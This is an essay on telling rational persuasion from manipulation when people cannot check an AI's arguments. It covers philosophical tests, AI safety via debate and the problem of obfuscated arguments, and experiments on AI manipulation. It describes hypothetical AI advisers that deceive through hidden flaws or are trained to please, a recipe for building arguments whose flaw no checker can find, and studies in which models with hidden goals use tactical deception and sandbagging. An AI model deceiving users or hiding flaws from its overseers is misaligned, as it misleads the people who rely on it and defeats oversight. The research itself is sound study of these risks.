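# Telling persuasion from manipulation when people cannot check an AI's arguments

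## The test of bypassed reason and what it assumes

Manipulation is influence on a person's beliefs or choices that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually think objectionable, though accounts differ on what makes it objectionable. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence that the person can weigh. Coercion narrows someone's options until only one makes sense, as a robber's threat does. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) draw these distinctions in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* and add that persuasion and coercion both happen openly, so someone who faces an argument or a threat usually knows it.

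One of the earliest sustained philosophical discussions of manipulation, by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King in 1986, came out of medical ethics, where the worry is consent. A patient whom a doctor has manipulated into an operation has arguably not agreed to it. Later writers took up advertising, election campaigns and "nudges", which are small changes to the way a choice is laid out. The same concern now applies to AI systems, because people ask them for advice about money, health and politics, and their developers have to decide which ways of changing a user's mind to allow. A system that knows more than its user can also produce arguments that the user cannot check, and these are hard to classify as persuasion or manipulation.

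Manipulation is usually identified by what may be called the bypassing test: an influence is manipulative if it changes a person's mind without going through their reasoning. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, described a similar view as dominant among philosophers, that manipulators either bypass or subvert the other person's rational capacities. AI companies use the test too. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, describes manipulation as influencing people through illegitimate means that "bypass their rational agency". The legitimate means it lists include sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and offering well-reasoned arguments.

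People can apply the test without first settling who is right, which is part of its appeal. For example, an observer can judge how a campaigner won a voter over without knowing whether the campaigner's policy is good.

### What bypassing could mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) distinguishes several possible meanings of "bypassing reason" and finds problems with each.

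On the strictest reading, an influence bypasses reason when it never engages deliberation. The standard example is subliminal advertising, in which a message to drink Coke flashes past too quickly for anyone to notice and the viewer then buys one. Such advertising probably does not work as people imagine, but if it did it would be a clear case. Gorin borrows a more elaborate example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a dean hires psychologists to brainwash a professor into working harder. But little else qualifies. The encyclopedia entry opens with ten tactics that Irving might use on Tonya, including charming her, exaggerating, making her feel guilty and threatening to sulk. Any of these could reasonably count as manipulation, yet none of them stops Tonya from deliberating.

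On a looser reading, an influence bypasses reason when the person does not notice it and so cannot take it into account. Susser and colleagues hold a version of this view, on which manipulation is hidden influence, meaning influence that the person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. On their view, a cafeteria manager who puts the healthier food at eye level so that customers will take more of it without thinking is plausibly manipulating them, though perhaps with good justification.

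But much manipulation is visible, including nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips. Some philosophers have answered that only the intention has to be hidden, but the encyclopedia entry gives the counterexample of a teenager who nags for a new phone and hides nothing. Susser and colleagues suspect instead that a person who guilt-trips someone openly has usually tried to do it covertly and failed. That may be right about guilt trips, but it doesn't fit nagging, which is open from the start.

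On the broadest reading, a person can deliberate knowingly and still have their reason bypassed, if something other than a reason influences the deliberation. Gorin describes officials who want to pass a law that will tighten their grip on power. They frighten the public through a compliant press and then present the bill as a security measure. Citizens do think about the bill, but fear makes them give too much weight to anything that promises safety. The encyclopedia entry gives counterexamples to this reading, in which non-rational influence seems innocent. Graphic pictures of the damage smoking does are not obviously manipulative, even when they tell smokers nothing new. Neither is dressing up for a job interview, although one good suit is poor evidence of what a candidate is like on an ordinary day. One could widen "reason" to include emotions that fit the situation, but then someone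 has to say which emotional appeals fit, and that is close to the question the test was supposed to answer.

Several philosophers now define manipulation by the harm it does to a person's reasoning, whether or not it bypasses that reasoning. For Massimo Renzo, a manipulator exploits someone's ability to respond to reasons in order to make them respond badly. It is hard to say which reasons count, since a person's actual reasons, the reasons they accept and their moral reasons can all differ. Other accounts are based on trickery, the exploitation of weakness or the influencer's carelessness about reasons.

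Almost all of these objections concern pressure, secrecy or feeling. An argument made calmly and openly passes the test on every reading of it. In a 2012 essay, the philosopher Daniel Dennett concluded that influence is not manipulative so long as it involves the person's rationality. Kamphorst and Kalis (2014), in *Why having one's rationality openly exploited might be considered manipulation*, replied that an influencer can adjust many things that affect how a person reasons and which reasons they end up endorsing, so an appeal to rationality alone cannot separate manipulation from other influence.

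Gorin raises a stronger objection. In a case he calls Trust Me, someone plans to tell an outrageous lie in two months and first builds trust by giving sensible advice, sound arguments and claims that are easy to verify. The listener's reasoning works perfectly throughout, but Gorin thinks the listener is still a victim of manipulation, which I find hard to deny.

 

Yet Gorin's listener can at least tell that the arguments are good ones. The bypassing test takes that ability for granted.

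### Would a bad argument have worked as well?

A person can be reasoning fully and still fail to tell good arguments from bad ones. Philosophers who study moral responsibility have terms for this difference. Fischer and Ravizza (1998), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, ask what kind of control people need over their actions to be fairly held responsible for them. They argue that the process behind the action must respond to reasons. This involves two abilities, recognising a reason and acting on it, and they demand more of the first.

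Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, illustrate the idea with a concert ticket. If you buy one for $50, whether you were responding to reasons depends on what you would have done at other prices. If you would have seen a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy, you have some ability to recognise reasons. The pattern also has to make sense, so a buyer who thinks $5 million is too much but $6 million is fine does not qualify. The requirement for acting on reasons is weaker. There only has to be one possible situation in which you see a sufficient reason to do otherwise and do otherwise because of it.

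The same idea applies to beliefs as well as actions. A belief or choice is reason-responsive if it would have been different had the reasons for it been different. For persuasion, the test is whether the person would still have been convinced had the argument been bad. If so, the quality of the argument made no difference to the outcome, however carefully the person thought about it. A transcript of the conversation cannot show this, because it records only the argument the person heard.

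The test's result can depend on which flaw the imagined argument has. A listener may catch a contradiction or an arithmetic error but miss that a formula does not apply to the soil in question. Todd and Tognazzini describe a case with the same structure. Their character Tony sees other people's pain as a reason not to slap them, but cannot see yours as a reason not to slap you. He responds to reasons in general but not to the one that matters. They propose an extra condition, that there must be some possible situation in which the same process is at work, the same reason is present, and the person recognises that reason.

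That condition may be enough for blame, but it looks too weak for persuasion, since a listener who would spot a flaw once in a thousand readings meets it. A test for persuasion should consider how often the listener would notice the flaw.

### Scrutiny that cannot tell the difference

Google DeepMind's current definition of rational persuasion depends on the listener's ability to scrutinize evidence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) sets out the definition as the basis for experiments on AI manipulation. Under this definition, rational persuasion provides relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and it succeeds only if the evidence "withstands [the listener's] rational scrutiny". Manipulation, by contrast, deliberately circumvents or weakens the listener's capacity to reason.

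"Withstands" can mean that the person looked hard and found nothing wrong. In that sense, a bad argument withstands scrutiny as well as a good one if its flaws are beyond the person's skill to find, however carefully they look. It can also mean that the evidence would survive examination by somebody competent. The definition then no longer depends on the listener's own reasoning, and whoever applies it must already know whether the argument is good. The two meanings agree only if people who scrutinise bad arguments tend to find what is wrong with them.

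The 2026 paper builds on a framework that did not have this problem, or at least not in the same place. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defined rationally persuasive output as output that offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, whether or not the listener scrutinizes it. An unsound argument fails that definition however convincing it is. But a listener who cannot tell whether the reasons are sound cannot apply the definition, and neither can an outside evaluator in the same position.

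How often people find themselves in that position depends on the gap between them and the persuader. A capability asymmetry is a gap in knowledge or reasoning that lets the persuader build arguments the listener cannot assess. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) describes one form of it, in which an AI agent in conversation can draw on a vast store of information and pick out points that a person could not validate in real time. An argument is uncheckable when the listener cannot establish its soundness with the time, skill and tools they have, so the same argument may be uncheckable for one person and easy for another to check.

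Even experts can be unable to check an AI's arguments for themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal AI system had proved that the equations describing fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) reports that some ten thousand software agents worked for 88 hours and produced a 166-page text and 616,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. When Gamburd wrote, soon after the announcement, nobody had publicly reported reading the whole text. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

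Mathematicians have good grounds to accept the proof anyway, because Lean checked it. An argument can be checkable even if nobody has understood it. Most arguments that people act on have no such checker.

### The councillor and the flood barrier

In an invented case, a town councillor must vote on two designs for a flood barrier. The cheaper one would save the town a great deal of money if it is safe. The councillor, who is not an engineer, asks an AI adviser. It gives her a 200-step engineering argument that the cheaper design is safe, running from river records through soil strength to the load on the barrier in a bad year. She spends a weekend checking the sums she can and asking about steps she does not follow, and the AI answers clearly and patiently. She finds nothing wrong and votes for the cheaper design. The case has four versions.

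- Version A: the argument is sound, and the barrier is safe.
- Version B: the AI knows that the conclusion is false, in the sense that its own calculations show the barrier failing, and it has built the argument around a flaw that she will not find.
- Version C: the AI's developers trained it to win the approval of the people it advises. It does not track whether the conclusion is true, and it would have argued just as well for the opposite conclusion had that been likelier to please her.
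- Version D: the AI is honest but mistaken. It has done its best, and one of the 200 steps is wrong.

The councillor's experience is the same in all four. She reads with the same care, asks the same questions and ends up equally convinced.

All four versions are rational persuasion by the bypassing test. She deliberated for a whole weekend, she knew that an AI was giving her an argument and what it was for, and nothing frightened or flattered her. Yet in version B the adviser has deceived her about whether a flood will reach people's houses, and few people would call that legitimate.

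A defender of the test could reply that something was hidden in version B. If the hidden thing is the flaw, version D would also count as manipulation, because the flaw is just as hidden there, even though the adviser made an honest mistake. If it is the adviser's knowledge that the conclusion is false, version B is manipulation and version D is not. Version C remains unclear, since a system that training has shaped to please need not have any hidden aim. In either case, the verdict no longer depends on the councillor's reasoning, which was the same in every version. *Claude's Constitution* also rules out the behaviour in version B, but the rule that most plainly forbids it is the one against asserting what the AI believes to be false, rather than the one against manipulation.

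Reason-responsiveness gives the opposite result, because she would still have been convinced if the argument had been bad, as version B shows. So even in version A, where the argument is sound and she is right, her belief does not respond to the argument's quality. Like Tony, she has a blind spot in the one place that matters, though she generally responds to reasons. She would have objected if the adviser had assumed that the river never rises, or if step 12 had contradicted step 11.

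Version A is not manipulation. She is in the ordinary position of anyone who takes good advice from an expert, and if every uncheckable argument were manipulative, an honest engineer could hardly explain a bridge to a town council without manipulating it. Her belief in version A also depends on the facts in one way. If the adviser there is honest and competent, it would have told her had the cheaper design been unsafe, and she would have believed that instead. In versions B and C, the adviser would still have argued that the design was safe. Her belief depends on the facts about the barrier through the adviser, and her weekend of scrutiny adds little to that dependence.

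She could hire an engineer. A competent one could work through two hundred steps in a few weeks and might be able to check the argument. How much this helps depends on whether an able critic can reliably find the flaw in a long argument by a more capable author.

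## Arguments whose flaw cannot be found

The engineer the councillor might hire would have to check the work of a more capable author. AI safety researchers have studied a case that should be easier, in which the critic is as capable as the author and only the person deciding is less capable. Even then, the critic can fail to find the flaw.

### Settling a large question by one small step

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a game for two AI systems and a human judge. Each system sees a question and states an answer. The systems then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses. "Debate" is now the general name for set-ups in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides.

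The three, who then worked at OpenAI, intended debate as a training method. A system that repeatedly debates a copy of itself should learn to give answers it can defend, and the people who use it afterwards need only see the answer. This depends on their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

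"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two systems debating where the judge should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears that Bali has nicer beaches or that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer. A full case for either place would be a tree of points, objections and replies too big to show anyone. But if each side always picks the objection most likely to win, the single path they follow through the tree is evidence about the rest of it. Similarly, an amateur can get a fair idea of which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching one game, without being able to evaluate the moves.

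The same method works on a long chain of steps. Suppose one system has reached a wrong result in a long calculation. It states the final value and the value at the halfway point. Its opponent names the half that contains the error, the system states the value in the middle of that half, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. Each round halves the number of steps left, so eight rounds are enough for the councillor's 200 steps and twenty for a million. Irving and colleagues also imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never studied. A critic claims that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8, and the dispute narrows to one inference that the judge can check without knowing what all the words mean. The critic cannot drop that objection and try another, because it has committed to where the first mistake is.

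Debate relies on an opponent who knows where the error is. The theoretical results in "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and its main experiment also gave the debaters an advantage over the judge. Two programs saw a handwritten digit that the judge, also a program, could not see. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing a pixel to the judge. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% from six that the debaters picked. The honest program could see the whole picture, so it always knew what was false in its opponent's claim.

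Irving and colleagues asked whether a debater might make a statement that looks logical but has a hidden flaw its opponent doesn't point out. They also suggested letting each debater see the other's internal state, which would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute".

### Knowing that an argument is wrong but not where

In late 2019 a team at OpenAI tried debate with people in all the roles. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the aim as finding rules that would let non-expert evaluators get correct answers from experts. People who knew physics argued over physics puzzles, one for the right answer and one for a wrong one, in front of paid online judges. The judges had to pass a test of attention and critical reasoning. They also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the puzzles would be hard for them.

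The dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the team found remedies for most of them. In a puzzle about melting icebergs, a debater used "the iceberg" in one place to mean the ice alone and in another to mean the ice plus the air bubble inside it. Barnes told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that the remedy was to question a saved copy of the debater that had seen nothing after the ambiguous words, so it would not know which meaning would be convenient later. With human debaters, a teammate who had read only that far could stand in for the copy.

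In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described a debating trick that had no remedy. They reported that a dishonest debater can often build an "obfuscated argument", a long argument for a false conclusion with a fatal error that even an able opponent can hardly find. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is wrong, yet neither can say which step fails, not even the one who built the argument.

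Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Encryption relies on numbers like it because multiplying two primes is easy and recovering them from the product is extremely hard. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors.

Two debaters argue over whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest one says that it does, runs a primality test and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest one picks a number X below the square root of RSA-2048 and claims that there is no factor below X and none from X up to the square root. If both claims were true, there would be no factors at all, because the smaller of two factors can't exceed the square root. The honest debater knows that one claim is false but cannot say which, because anyone who could reliably do that could find a factor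 by repeatedly splitting the range. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a version in which the dishonest debater divides the candidates into many ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. At most two of those claims are false, and the opponent has no better option than to check every range.

The dishonest debater can make the same complaint, saying that there must be a mistake in the proof that the test is reliable, but that the proof is long and he doesn't know where the mistake is. Any step the judge checks will be right if it comes from the honest argument, and almost always right if it comes from the dishonest one.

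RSA-2048 still serves as an example. It has 2,048 bits, while the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored has 896, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026) reported that rumours of a break were circulating in December 2026 but that no laboratory had announced one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat debate. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number, so a mistake in the proof would have been found. But they were worried because they could make similar arguments about ordinary physics questions, where nothing about the argument looks odd.

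### How to hide a flaw from everyone

One recipe for an argument whose flaw cannot be found starts with an answer the debater has to defend, which may be false. She picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The claim has to sound like something an honest debater would bring up, and it has to be substantial enough to support the answer. She argues that the claim is true and that the answer follows from it. Then she does the same for each part of that argument.

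Suppose the cheaper flood barrier is unsafe, and an adviser argues that it is safe by claiming that the soil under it drains quickly, and that if the soil drains quickly, the barrier will hold. In strict logic, exactly one of these claims is false. If the soil drains quickly, the second claim is false, because the barrier will not hold. If it drains slowly, the first is false. An adviser who thinks the soil is about equally likely to drain quickly or slowly cannot tell which claim is false. Splitting each claim in the same way gives four claims, one of them false. After eight rounds there are 256 claims, each with about a 0.4% chance of being the false one.

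Eight rounds of halving were also enough to find one bad step among 200, but only if the critic knew which half to choose every time. A critic who guesses has one chance in 256 of finding it. The adviser could not identify the bad step either, so even seeing all of its reasoning would reveal only that it did not believe its conclusion.

### What the judge sees

Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when a few flawed steps make it invalid, it is so long that a simple search is unlikely to find those steps, and neither debater knows where they are. The honest debater can then say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

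An honest argument can put the judge in the same position. If it is long and conjunctive, meaning that nearly every step has to hold, the dishonest debater can claim that it contains enough errors to fail but that he can't find them. Either way, the judge has a complicated argument and two debaters who disagree about whether a flaw is unlikely enough for her to trust it.

The honest debater could still win by convincing the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there had been one. But that may not be true, or the honest debater may not know whether it is. Even if he does know, it may be only from working through many similar problems, and he cannot give the judge that experience in a debate.

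Obfuscated arguments may be hard to recognise by their form. Nobody came to believe the conclusion for the reasons the argument gives, but that is often true of honest experts' arguments too. An expert who sees the answer by instinct, or with a shortcut, has to spell out a longer route for a layperson. Honest arguments can also be long. Barnes and Christiano sketched honest arguments for two of their physics answers, and each already had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument tree filled in. At the ends of the branches, where the judge had to decide, even the widest disagreement between the debaters was about 100% against 96%, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater.

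Readers of the 2020 post suggested that the honest debater could instead start a debate about whether the other argument is of this suspicious kind. But the debater may have no grounds beyond a feeling that one approach to a physics problem is messy and another is clean, and a judge who has never done such problems can't use that feeling to decide.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* offers a partial remedy for the RSA case. The honest debater multiplies two primes of his own choosing and asks a fresh copy of his opponent about the product. If the copy claims that a range contains no factor when it does, the debater can prove the claim false, because he chose the factors. This shows that the opponent has been claiming knowledge it lacks. The method needs test questions that the opponent cannot tell from real ones, and for some problems writing such questions is as hard as solving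 the problem. As one reader pointed out, an opponent could also answer "I don't know".

Mathematicians have sometimes taken years to find the flaw in an honest argument. In 1989 Vladimir Voevodsky and Michael Kapranov published a theorem, and in 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument implying that it was false. Simpson could not show where their proof went wrong. Voevodsky (2014), in *Univalent Foundations*, recalled that this left it unclear whether the proof or the counterexample was mistaken, and that he was sure of the proof until the autumn of 2013. Another of his papers contained a false lemma that several groups of specialists studied in seminars for years, starting in 1993, without noticing the error. Voevodsky found it around 2000, when a colleague was taking notes on his lectures and checking every step.

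The evidence from the debates themselves is weaker. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and saw no easy way to find the flaws without checking every claim. But they did not systematically show the arguments to other experts, and Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly demonstrated the effect by experiment. They had made a number of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that a person could get good at making them with practice.

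### Which long arguments can be trusted

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a long argument deserves trust only if random checks would expose its flaw, should it have one. Some arguments are small enough for this. Others are robust, meaning they fail only if many of their steps are wrong, so a random check of a failed argument has a good chance of finding an error. They believe many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither small nor robust enough.

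The claim behind this comes from complexity theory, which sorts questions by how much computing it takes to settle them. Irving and colleagues had shown that a judge of modest power who listens to debaters of unlimited power can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. These are the questions that a computer can answer with a manageable amount of memory, even if the work takes an astronomical amount of time. ("Manageable" here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.)

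Barnes and Christiano argue that if debaters can do only a manageable amount of computing, as is true of real debaters, then debate can be trusted only for conclusions in a class called MA (for Merlin–Arthur). Theorists believe this class is much smaller than the one debate could handle if debaters had unlimited computing power. In MA, Merlin supplies a complete proof of manageable length, and Arthur checks it with the help of some random choices. Debate then saves little work, because somebody could check the whole argument directly if it is short enough for the debaters to write out, and the debate cannot establish that a longer argument is sound.

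This is a serious restriction, because experts know many things that they could not prove to a layperson in this way. An expert may be justified in being 90% sure of an answer but unable, in any reasonable time, to write an argument for it that a layperson could verify step by step. Newer forms of debate, such as the one that *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes, can confirm only arguments that do not hinge on single steps. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves that no form of debate can do better for this class of problems if it uses human judges only to answer questions.

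### Checking ten steps out of two hundred

The councillor has no opponent to tell her which half of the argument to look at. If the argument is obfuscated, an opponent would not help much, since according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the opponent could do no better than guess at random. So suppose she picks steps at random herself.

The calculation needs some assumptions, most of which favour her. The argument has 200 steps, and either all of them are sound or exactly one is flawed. A flaw is equally likely to be in any step. Before she checks anything, she considers the two possibilities equally likely. She can check any step she chooses and always judges correctly whether it is flawed.

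If there is a flaw and she checks ten of the 200 steps, she has a 5% chance of finding it. Suppose she checks the same ten steps in 400 such arguments, of which 200 are sound and the other 200 each have a flaw in a different step. She will catch ten of the flawed arguments, leaving 390 that pass, of which 200 are sound. Ten clean checks should therefore raise her confidence that the argument is sound from 50% to 200 in 390, or about 51.3%.

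After k checks that find no flaw, the probability she gives to the argument being sound should be 200/(400 − k). She needs about 178 such checks to be justified in being 90% confident.

People also raise false alarms. If she wrongly faults a good step 1% of the time, and her mistakes are independent, she has about a 17% chance (0.99^178) of getting through 178 good steps without a false alarm, so she would wrongly fault a sound argument of that length about 83% of the time.

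| Steps checked | Chance of finding the flaw, if there is one | Justified belief that the argument is sound, if she finds nothing | Chance of wrongly faulting a sound argument, with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 51.3% | 10% |
| 50 | 25% | 57.1% | 39% |
| 100 | 50% | 66.7% | 63% |
| 178 | 89% | 90.1% | 83% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 87% |

At 178 checks she would fault about 98% of flawed arguments and 83% of sound ones, so finding a fault should lower her belief that the argument is sound only from 50% to about 46%. Rechecking the steps she faulted would help if she had been careless, but if she had faulted a step because she doesn't know enough engineering, she would probably fault it again.

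She would need to check far fewer steps if the argument were robust. If it could fail only when at least 20 of its 200 steps were wrong, checking 20 steps at random would give her about a 90% chance of finding an error in a failed argument.

Several of the assumptions are too optimistic. The councillor can check only some of the steps, mainly the sums. If an adviser knows which ones and puts the flaw elsewhere, finding no errors gives her no evidence that the argument is sound, and her confidence in it should stay at 50%. If she misses half of the flaws she looks at, checking all 200 steps and finding nothing justifies only 67% confidence, even if she never mistakes a sound step for a flawed one. An engineer she hired could also work through every step and miss a subtle error.

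Assuming there is just one flaw makes her task harder than it might be, since a careless argument may have a dozen. So does the starting belief of 50%, if she has good reason to trust the adviser. If she starts at 90% instead, ten clean checks take her to about 90.5%. Her confidence is justified if the adviser deserves the trust, but almost none of it comes from the checking.

Her belief responds to the quality of the argument only to the extent that it would differ between sound arguments and flawed ones. If she starts at 50% and raises her confidence by exactly as much as ten clean checks justify, she ends at 51.3% for every sound argument and for 95 out of every 100 flawed ones. If she treats the clean checks as good enough to vote yes, she also votes yes on those 95 flawed arguments, even though she judged every step she checked correctly.

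## What current evaluations of AI manipulation count

The councillor cannot tell from the argument whether her adviser has misled her, but researchers who test AI systems for manipulation can study the whole conversation from outside. Most of them apply the bypassing test by listing tactics that tend to get round a person's reasoning and counting how often a model uses them.

Google DeepMind's list comes from El-Sayed and colleagues, who borrow a distinction from the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby. Manipulation can bypass reason by working outside a person's awareness, or counter it by stirring up emotions or desires that the person notices but that go against their considered judgement. Both kinds can exploit mental shortcuts, such as the habit of weighing a loss more heavily than an equal gain. After consulting outside experts, Akbulut and colleagues chose eight "cues" from a longer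 list: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, making someone doubt the people and institutions around them, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity.

They also separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong done to someone by trying to subvert their reasoning, whether or not the attempt works. They estimate it by the share of a model's replies that contain at least one cue. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action is bad for the person. They estimate it by the number of people who change their beliefs or behaviour, which they call "persuasive efficacy" because ordinary persuasion can change people too.

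### Ten thousand people and a one-sided adviser

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each participant gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Some rated a public policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. Others divided a sum of money between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two health supplements.

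About a third of the participants then read a set of cards that favoured one side. The rest had a conversation of at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them to one side. Under "explicit steering", the model was instructed to use manipulative cues. Under "non-explicit steering", it had the same goal but was instructed not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

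Afterwards the participants gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it. They could take a free step, such as signing a petition or asking to talk to a financial adviser. They could also give up some of their bonus payment to donate to a campaign, invest in their chosen funds or try a supplement.

The table gives odds ratios relative to the cards, so 1 means the model did no better than the cards. In finance, for example, 35% of the people who started on the opposite side switched after reading the cards, and 65% switched after talking to the explicitly steered model. Those are odds of about 0.54 and 1.87, which give an odds ratio of 3.44. Brackets mark results whose 95% confidence interval includes 1.

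| Topic and steering | Opinion strengthened | Opinion reversed | Took a free step | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, explicit | 4.76 | 3.44 | (1.20) | 1.52 |
| Finance, non-explicit | 3.53 | 3.05 | (1.16) | 1.38 |
| Public policy, explicit | 1.46 | 2.10 | 1.34 | (1.25) |
| Public policy, non-explicit | 1.39 | 1.83 | 1.25 | (1.25) |
| Health, explicit | (1.04) | 1.42 | (1.07) | (1.16) |
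| Health, non-explicit | 0.73 | (0.79) | (1.05) | (1.02) |

The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where the non-explicitly steered version strengthened fewer opinions than the cards did. This may be partly because the health cards, which were written as reviews from a focus group, changed more minds than the cards on the other two topics. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures.

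These figures measure how much more a one-sided conversation influences people than one-sided cards do. They do not separate manipulation from rational persuasion, since no participant talked to a model without a hidden goal. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that, in finance, talking to the model may have helped people engage with the technical details.

The figures also don't show whether anyone ended up with a worse opinion, because the funds and supplements were fictitious and none was better than another.

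### More tactics without more success

The researchers had a second AI model check every reply in the public policy conversations for the cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. The two versions still did not differ significantly on any of the four public policy outcomes, although the explicitly steered model should have persuaded more people if the cues were responsible for the persuasion.

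The pattern was less consistent elsewhere. Explicit steering strengthened more opinions in finance and did better on both belief measures in health, but the researchers did not count cues in those conversations.

People were less likely to move towards the model's goal in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, but more likely to do so where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These correlations are weak evidence of causation, because the model may have appealed to fear when somebody was already resisting. The researchers also tested many pairs of cues and outcomes without correcting for the number of tests.

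They conclude that evaluators need to measure process and outcome separately. Their review of earlier work suggests one reason why the two give different results. In large experiments on political persuasion, AI models were persuasive mainly because of how much factual information their replies contained. If that holds more widely, a cue count leaves out much of what changes people's minds, including influence that is acceptable under the bypassing test.

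Cues can be hard to count accurately. The AI judge agreed with experts about 95% of the time on a set of clear examples, but its accuracy against human labels was 57% on a harder set, made up of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Some cues also depend on facts outside the conversation. For instance, a statement counts as an appeal to fear only if the speaker exaggerates a real danger or makes one up, so a judge who does not know how likely a flood is cannot tell whether a warning about it is exaggerated.

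### Scoring strategies and warning users

In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) use a list of 15 strategies, including fabrication, faked authority, excessive flattery, emotional blackmail and several kinds of concealment. They tested 13 models on 1,000 scenarios each, ranging from consumer advice to emotional support. In every scenario, the tested model talked for four turns with another model playing the user. They gave the tested model a hidden objective and a description of the user's weaknesses, and instructed it to write down its strategy before each reply.

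An AI judge read the private strategy and the reply, then scored each of the 15 strategies from 0 to 10. Four models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged more than 30 out of a possible 150 points. GPT-5.4, which has similar general ability, scored significantly lower.

The judge also rated how well the simulated user kept an independent judgement. Models with higher manipulation scores left the user less independent, a strong correlation of about −0.89. But the set-up partly accounts for this, because the instructions told the simulated user to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the AI hit a weakness, and the same judge gave both ratings.

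Two of the strategies resemble what the adviser does in version B of the councillor's case, where it knows its conclusion is false. "Tactical deception" means professing to share the user's goals while working towards something else, and "strategic sandbagging" means hiding a settled conclusion behind apparent neutrality. Both were among the three most common strategies, but neither was associated with a loss of independence, and Yue and colleagues count them among the lower-impact strategies. However, a judge might mistake a user whom a model has steered well for one who has made up their own mind.

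Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, used a list of tactics to warn people during a conversation. They had 488 people ask an AI agent for advice, without telling them that it had a harmful hidden objective. For example, the agent might push someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. About half of the participants used an interface called DISARM, which tagged replies that used any of 17 tactics, starting with the agent's third reply. Clicking on a tagged reply highlighted the relevant words and showed the hidden incentive behind them.

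People's agreement with the harmful belief rose by an average of 15.3 points on a 100-point scale without the warnings and 3.3 points with them. Everyone in the experiment was talking to a manipulative agent, so we still don't know how much a mistaken warning would put people off good advice.

The tags were accurate because Smith and colleagues had told the agent to choose a tactic and an incentive before writing each reply, and the interface displayed those choices. They had first tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled the same 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with scores between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier barely agreed with them, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which tests a similar warning tool, avoids this problem by scripting 10 of the 28 replies each participant sees,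 so the researchers know in advance which ones are manipulative.

### The flood barrier case

The councillor's adviser gave her 200 steps of engineering with no false urgency, flattery or faked authority. Counting such cues in the conversation would therefore give a total close to zero in all four versions, including version B.

Akbulut and colleagues' definition of manipulation covers version B, because it includes misrepresenting information to bypass informed reasoning. But none of their eight cues is likely to detect it. The closest is the false promise, which a judge could apply only if they knew the barrier would not hold.

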